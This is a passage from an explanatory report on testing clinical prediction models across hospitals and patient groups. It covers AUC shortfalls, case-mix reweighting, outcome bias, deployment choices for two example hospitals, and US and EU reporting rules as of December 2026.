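SLIN and HIT II have almost the same observed AUC, but for different reasons. In SLIN, the AUC is about as high as it could be for patients with such similar risks, and refitting the model doesn't raise it. In HIT II, the AUC is 0.08 lower than expected. Refitting recovers about half of that shortfall, so the original weights were partly wrong for HIT II. The remaining shortfall suggests that the predictors were less informative there, which new weights can't fix.

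A nearly unchanged AUC isn't always reassuring. In HIT I, the observed AUC of 0.72 was slightly above the original 0.71, but the patients' risks varied more, so the AUC should have been higher still. In APOE, the predictors were more informative than the model implied, and the AUC was higher than expected.

The same comparison works for groups of hospitals. Van Klaveren and colleagues built a model using patients from 19 European centres in the CRASH head injury trial, where the expected AUC was 0.85. At 36 centres outside Europe it was 0.83, so differences in case mix account for only about 0.02. After they corrected the predicted risks to match the outcomes at those centres, the expected AUC fell to 0.78, so errors in the predicted risks mattered more than case mix.

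The expected AUC can't show that a predictor is missing. In the population that lacked a laboratory test, the expected and observed AUCs are both 0.58, and refitting the model with the same predictors doesn't change the AUC. In small groups, a refitted model's AUC also tends to be too high unless researchers use cross-validation, and even then a group with 20 cases is too small for a useful estimate.

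### Reweighting to a common case mix

Reweighting asks what a group's AUC would be if its patients resembled those of another group. Suppose two groups have patients at the same three levels of true risk, but in different proportions:

| True risk | Group with varied risks | Group with similar risks | Weight for each patient with similar risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% of patients | 10% of patients | 4.5 |
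| 20% | 10% of patients | 80% of patients | 0.125 |
| 35% | 45% of patients | 10% of patients | 4.5 |

A correct model has an AUC of 0.73 in the group with varied risks and 0.58 in the group with similar risks. Weighting the second group to match the first group's case mix raises its AUC to 0.73, so case mix explains the whole gap. The weighted estimate is less precise, because a fifth of the second group's patients carry 90% of the weight. It is roughly as precise as an unweighted estimate from a quarter as many patients.

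Real patients differ in many ways at once, so researchers usually train a second model to predict which group a patient belongs to and calculate the weights from its predictions. *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination* (2023) tested this on eight models for blood clots in the deep veins and 12 data sets. The AUCs varied less between data sets after weighting, so case mix explained part of the variation. In simulations, the method gave unbiased results only when the weighting model was flexible enough and the groups overlapped. For example, reweighting can't make the original narrow group resemble the wide one, because the narrow group has no patients with a risk of 5% or 35%.

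*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a related method that splits a change in average error into two parts, one due to a different mix of patients and the other due to different outcomes among patients with the same predictor values. The method then looks for subgroups in which either part is large, and for the predictors responsible. It uses errors that can be averaged over patients, so it doesn't directly explain a change in AUC.

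An AUC gap can be harmful even if it disappears after reweighting, as the example of the blood test for older patients showed. If the gap remains, it could come from different predictor effects, poorer measurements or an unrecorded predictor, and reweighting alone can't show which.

### When the outcome itself is biased

All these tests can give false reassurance if the recorded outcomes are biased. Suppose doctors again find only 5 of the 25 cases among the low-risk patients in the wide group. Refitting the model to these records would lower those patients' predicted risk from 5% to 1%. The expected AUC would then equal the observed AUC of 0.79, and the calibration would look perfect. If doctors used the new predictions to decide whom to test, they would probably test low-risk patients even less and miss more cases. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* warns of this feedback loop.

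More records of the same kind would not correct the error. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* suggests predicting a different outcome that is less prone to bias, such as a laboratory result rather than a doctor's diagnosis. But that helps only if patients in every group get the laboratory test. A hospital could instead test a random sample of patients from each group, whatever their scores, and compare the results with its records. In the wide group, testing 200 of the low-risk patients should find about ten cases, whereas the hospital would expect about two from its records.

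## Deciding whether and where to deploy a model

Suppose a network owns hospitals A and B from the earlier example, where a model predicting readmission within 30 days had an AUC of 0.81 overall, but only 0.70 at A and 0.60 at B. The network would send a nurse to the home of every patient with a predicted risk of 20% or more, so it accepts up to four unneeded visits for each visit to a patient who would be readmitted without one.

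Each hospital discharged 1,000 patients last year. Hospital A treats many people with chronic illnesses, and 300 of its patients came back. Hospital B mostly does planned surgery, and only 30 came back.

With 30 cases, B's AUC has a 95% confidence interval of 0.49 to 0.71. The 0.10 difference between the hospitals has an interval of −0.01 to 0.21, so chance could explain it. If the network added three earlier years of records and B's AUC stayed at 0.60 with 120 cases, the interval would narrow to 0.55 to 0.65. Older records help only if the hospital's patients and data systems haven't changed much.

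If the predicted risks are right at A and nobody has adjusted them for B, the model predicts about 110 readmissions at B, where 30 occurred. The ratio of observed to predicted readmissions is 0.27, with an interval of 0.19 to 0.39, so these 30 readmissions are enough to show that the predicted risks are much too high at B.

### What each option would achieve

These are the results to expect at the 20% threshold, assuming normally distributed scores:

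| Policy | Patients visited | Of these, heading for readmission | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: use the model | 706 | 259 | 0.147 |
| A: visit everyone | 1,000 | 300 | 0.125 |
| B: use the model unchanged | 112 | 6 | −0.021 |
| B: recalibrate the model first | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: visit everyone | 1,000 | 30 | −0.213 |

Deploying the model everywhere would help A but leave B worse off than with no model. At B, only one visit in 19 would go to a patient heading for readmission.

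Deploying the model only at A avoids this. To justify that choice, the network needs the model's AUC, calibration and net benefit at A, but it doesn't have to resolve the AUC at B first. B's patients would get no visits, but few if any of them have a risk as high as 20%.

A local threshold is a good solution when a model ranks patients well but its scores run higher at one hospital than at another, as in the sepsis study. It doesn't help much at B. To catch 60% of the cases there, the network would have to visit 462 patients, 18 of whom were going to be readmitted. Choosing 462 patients at random would find about 14.

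Recalibration would lower the average predicted risk at B from about 11% to 3%. No patient there would then reach the threshold, so the model would neither help nor harm patients. Recalibration is more useful where the model ranks patients better. Riley and colleagues advise researchers to expect some miscalibration in any new setting and note that a miscalibrated model can still be clinically useful.

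Retraining can raise the AUC itself. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe a model that predicts heavy bleeding after childbirth. Its AUC was only 0.60 when researchers tested it on 87,662 deliveries elsewhere, but refitting it to local data raised the AUC to 0.75. However, B's 30 cases a year are too few to train a reliable model, and models developed on small data sets tend to be badly calibrated on new patients.

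Even with an AUC of 0.75, a well-calibrated model would flag only about five of B's 1,000 patients at the 20% threshold, because readmission is rare there. Retraining would be more useful if the network had a cheaper treatment, such as a phone call worth making at a 5% risk. The retrained model would then prompt calls to 14 of the 30 patients who would be readmitted without intervention, along with 146 unneeded calls. The recalibrated original model would reach only 3 of the 30, with 47 unneeded calls.

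The network could also run the model silently, calculating scores without showing them to staff. Riley and colleagues stress that a test should use the predictors as they are at the time the hospital would make the prediction. Old records may contain diagnoses or corrections that staff entered later, and a silent trial avoids this problem. It also prevents the nurses' visits from changing the outcomes the test depends on. Within weeks, the network would learn whether the data reach the model correctly and how many patients it flags. But it couldn't estimate B's AUC until enough patients had been readmitted.

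Not using the model makes sense when no version of it improves on current care, or when nobody has time to respond to its alerts. That seems to be the right choice for home visits at B.

### Matching the option to the cause

The best option depends on why the AUC is low, and several of the tests described earlier help to find out:

| Likely cause | Evidence | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Wide interval that includes the other sites' AUCs | Collect more cases, running the model silently if necessary |
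| Patients with similar risks | Observed AUC matches the expected AUC, and refitting doesn't raise it | Check net benefit, then deploy or decline |
| Predictors with different effects | Observed AUC is below the expected AUC, and refitting raises it | Retrain, if there are enough cases |
| Missing or inaccurate measurements | Fewer tests or more errors in the records | Improve the data or add predictors |
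| Biased recorded outcomes | Chart reviews or random testing find missed cases | Correct the outcomes before judging the model |

Where the AUC is adequate but the risks are uniformly too high or too low, the network can recalibrate or set a local threshold.

The spread of predicted risks at B implies an expected AUC of about 0.70. With the current 30 cases, the network can't yet tell whether the true AUC there is 0.60 or 0.70. If more data confirm an AUC of 0.60, the similarity of B's patients can't fully explain the low value, and the network should look for predictors that work differently at B or for faults in the data.

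Whether to deploy a model also depends on its purpose. In *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)*, Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues (2024) report 31 points on which at least three quarters of a 14-member expert panel agreed. The panel separated decisions in which a patient mainly wants an accurate prediction, such as whether to have a prostate biopsy, from those in which a patient wants high priority, such as transplant allocation. It urged great caution in using a model for a new type of decision or in a markedly different population. One example is moving a model from a hospital for chronic illness to one for planned surgery.

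### Whether every hospital should run its own test

Alexey Youssef and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* in 2023 that recurring local validation should replace external validation, the usual test on data from other sites. Under their proposal, each hospital would test a model on its own patients before using it and at regular intervals afterwards. Hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and clinical practices, and all of these change over time, so a good result at one hospital may not hold at another, or at the same hospital later.

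Epic told Wong and colleagues that version 2 of its sepsis model had AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong and colleagues found roughly similar AUCs, 0.82 to 0.92, at the four health systems they studied, but a hospital could not have worked out its own threshold from Epic's figures.

The AUC also does not measure how early a model's warnings come. Wong and colleagues compared the timing of the sepsis model's alerts with the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics. Among the patients whose sepsis the model caught, the median alert came 7.1 hours before that sign in Michigan, where the AUC was 0.82, but only 1.4 hours before it at Emory, where the AUC was 0.90. A hospital might reasonably prefer Michigan's earlier warnings, despite the lower AUC and many more false alarms.

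Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital using the model test it locally, and write that hospitals commonly adopt such tools without doing so.

The main objection is that many hospitals have too few events and too few staff. The number of cases a test needs depends on its purpose. These are approximate figures for an event rate of 3%, with the time that B would need to collect them:

| Purpose of the test | Cases needed | Time at B |
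|---|---|---|
| Estimate an AUC near 0.60 to within 0.10 | 35 | 1 year |
| Show that the AUC is above 0.60, if it is really 0.70 | 70 | 2 years |
| Estimate the ratio of observed to predicted cases to within about 20% | 110 | 4 years |
| Estimate an AUC near 0.60 to within 0.05 | 140 | 5 years |
| Show that the AUC is above 0.60, if it is really 0.65 | 290 | 10 years |

(The second and last rows give an 80% chance of success.)

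About 100 to 150 cases is therefore a reasonable target for testing a model at one hospital, but detecting small differences takes many more. By the time Hospital B had collected 140 cases, the model might no longer be in use. Epic, for example, released the two versions of its sepsis model only four years apart.

Frequent testing makes the problem worse. If B calculated its AUC every three months, it would have seven or eight cases each time and a margin of error of about 0.22. A true AUC of 0.60 could easily appear as 0.45 one quarter and 0.75 the next.

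Riley and colleagues' view of external validation is more helpful to small hospitals. They agree that a test should represent the population and setting where the model will be used, but they argue that each good result in a different setting also makes it more likely that the model will work in places where nobody has tested it. B could therefore learn from tests at other hospitals that mainly do planned surgery, especially if their AUCs were similar.

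Both sides are partly right, and they disagree less if "local validation" includes more than the AUC. Even a small hospital can check within weeks that the software reads its data correctly and produces a manageable number of alerts. After a year it can detect large errors in the predicted risks, as B can with 30 cases. To estimate the AUC, it will usually have to pool results with similar hospitals or use a statistical method that combines its own data with theirs. If every small hospital had to prove a good AUC by itself, whether it passed would depend mostly on its size.

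### Setting a minimum AUC for every group

The network might adopt a rule that no model can be used at a hospital, or for a racial or ethnic group, where its AUC is below 0.65. This rule would have kept the model out of hospital B, where its AUC was 0.60 and it would have done harm, despite its overall AUC of 0.81. It would also give the developer a reason to collect more data on patients the model ranks badly.

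A developer can meet a limit on the gap between groups by making the model worse for the best-served group. A minimum for each group gives no direct reason to do this, although a developer might still accept it to bring another group up to the minimum. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite research in which penalising differences between groups during training made predictions worse within the groups.

But requiring a minimum AUC can keep a useful model from being deployed. In the earlier narrow group, where each patient's true risk was either 15% or 25%, a model that predicted these risks exactly had an AUC of only 0.58, so the rule would exclude it. At a 20% threshold, the model would flag the 500 higher-risk patients, 125 of whom would have the event. Its net benefit would be 0.031, compared with 0 for treating everyone or no one.

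The Stanford heart failure model had an AUC of 0.66 for patients over 80. A minimum AUC of 0.70 would have ruled out using it for them, even if it was more accurate than their doctors' estimates.

Chance would also decide whether many groups meet a minimum AUC of 0.65. A group with 30 events among 1,000 patients and a true AUC of 0.70 would fail about 18% of the time. With ten such groups, there is an 86% chance that at least one would fail. A group of the same size with a true AUC of 0.60 would pass about 18% of the time.

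The network could instead require the whole confidence interval to be above 0.65. That would protect patients better from a bad model, but the group with a true AUC of 0.70 would then fail about 85% of the time. Small minorities would lose access to the model mainly because they have too few patients to produce a narrow interval.

The consequences of excluding a patient group from a model depend on what happens to patients without a score. A doctor and patient can still discuss a biopsy without one. But if the hospital uses the scores to allocate scarce places in a programme, patients in the excluded group may have no way to get a place. Ladin and colleagues say that even the most accurate model doesn't guarantee a fair distribution in such cases. They recommend an open process with a right of appeal where people can't agree on what would be fair.

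A minimum AUC seems most useful as a trigger for investigation. If the model's AUC for a group falls below the minimum, the hospital should find out why, and should keep the model switched off for that group if using it has no more net benefit than current care. If a group has too few cases to tell, the hospital should record the result as unknown.

### Reporting standards and the law

Few rules require anyone to give a hospital the AUCs it would need for these decisions. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting checklist for prediction model studies, comes closest for subgroups. Researchers should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and report differences between hospitals if they examined them. TRIPOD-Cluster, described earlier, calls for results from each hospital. Both checklists are voluntary unless a journal requires them. Wong and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI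 and published AUCs for each site by age, sex, race and ethnicity in a supplement.

PROBAST+AI (2025) is a tool for judging how far to trust such a study. It updates PROBAST, whose questions Riley and colleagues recommend for checking test data. These include whether the researchers chose suitable patients and determined everyone's outcome in the same way, and whether the predictors would be available when the hospital uses the model. A purchaser can ask the same questions about a vendor's results, but the tool doesn't require vendors to publish any.

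A US rule that required some disclosure about predictive tools is about to end. The rule comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal agency that certifies hospital record software. Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool has had to give users 31 pieces of information about that tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Many people called this list a model card.

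According to the official guide *Decision support interventions* (2024), developers had to provide measures of validity and fairness in test data from the same source as the training data. They also had to list the same measures for data from elsewhere and for the hospital's own data, but could mark these as unavailable. The rule did not specify the AUC or any other measure, and did not require separate results from each site, so a developer could comply without giving a hospital the results it most needed.

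ONC published a new rule, HTI-5, on October 28, 2026. It takes effect on December 28, except for a few amendments that start on January 1, according to the US Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. The proposed version would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, as ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* explains. The final rule removes only 14, but it still abolishes the model cards.

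Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the HTI-5 rule also ends developers' duties to manage the risks of their predictive tools and to keep information about those tools up to date.

ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), argues that fewer requirements will give developers more time for what hospitals and doctors need. Nonalgorithmic adds that ONC found clinicians rarely opened the model cards, and thought other federal rules should deal with the safety of algorithms. Most public comments opposed removing the model card requirement. Some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software, not clinicians. This is a strong objection, because a purchasing committee can use a table of results even if no doctor opens it. Hospitals that want the information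 will now have to require it in their contracts, and again with each update.

One remaining federal rule is based on Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation applies the ban to tools that support decisions about patient care. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The regulation doesn't require an AUC for each group. A model that leaves out race can still rank patients within one racial group poorly, and a hospital that checked only the inputs would miss this. Ladin and colleagues observe that hospitals face liability for discriminatory decisions but have no agreed standard for testing fairness.

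The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended that makers of AI devices report performance in relevant subgroups, but FDA guidance is not binding. Many predictive tools inside hospital record systems fall outside FDA review, as Nonalgorithmic notes.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further, but its requirements for AI in medical devices don't yet apply in December 2026. The Act treats many medical AI systems as high-risk. Their makers will have to state in the instructions, "when appropriate", how well the system performs for specific groups of people, and hospitals will have to monitor the systems they use. The Act originally set a start date of August 2, 2027 for AI in medical devices, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year.

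| Standard or rule | Status in December 2026 | Results by site | Results by subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Voluntary | Encouraged, if examined | Encouraged |
| TRIPOD-Cluster | Voluntary | Encouraged | Authors should discuss subgroups |
| ONC's model cards | End on December 28 | Not required | Some measure of fairness required |
| Section 1557 | In force | Not required | Not required |
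| FDA draft guidance, 2025 | Not binding | Not required | Encouraged |
| EU AI Act, medical devices | Not yet in force | Not required | Required "when appropriate" |

### The table a purchaser should ask for

No American rule guarantees that a hospital will get results by hospital and patient group, so it should ask the vendor for them before signing a contract. The vendor should state the model version, the dates of the data, how the outcome was defined and any patients left out. If the model updates its scores during a patient's stay, the hospital also needs to know whether the results describe whole stays or single predictions, and how early the alerts came compared with when staff recognised the problem.

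The results themselves fit in one table. Here it is for the network's two hospitals at the 20% threshold, with invented racial groups and assuming that the model works equally well for all groups within each hospital:

| Site and group | Patients | Cases | AUC (95% interval) | Observed / predicted cases (95% interval) | Cases flagged | False alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
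| A, all | 1,000 | 300 | 0.70 (0.66 to 0.74) | 1.00 (0.91 to 1.10) | 259 | 447 | 0.147 |
| A, White | 600 | 180 | 0.70 (0.65 to 0.75) | 1.00 (0.88 to 1.13) | 155 | 268 | 0.147 |
| A, Black | 300 | 90 | 0.70 (0.63 to 0.77) | 1.00 (0.84 to 1.19) | 78 | 134 | 0.147 |
| A, other or unknown | 100 | 30 | 0.70 (0.58 to 0.82) | 1.00 (0.74 to 1.35) | 26 | 45 | 0.147 |
| B, all | 1,000 | 30 | 0.60 (0.49 to 0.71) | 0.27 (0.19 to 0.39) | 6 | 106 | −0.021 |
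| B, Black | 100 | 3 | Too few cases | Too few cases | 1 | 11 | Too few cases |
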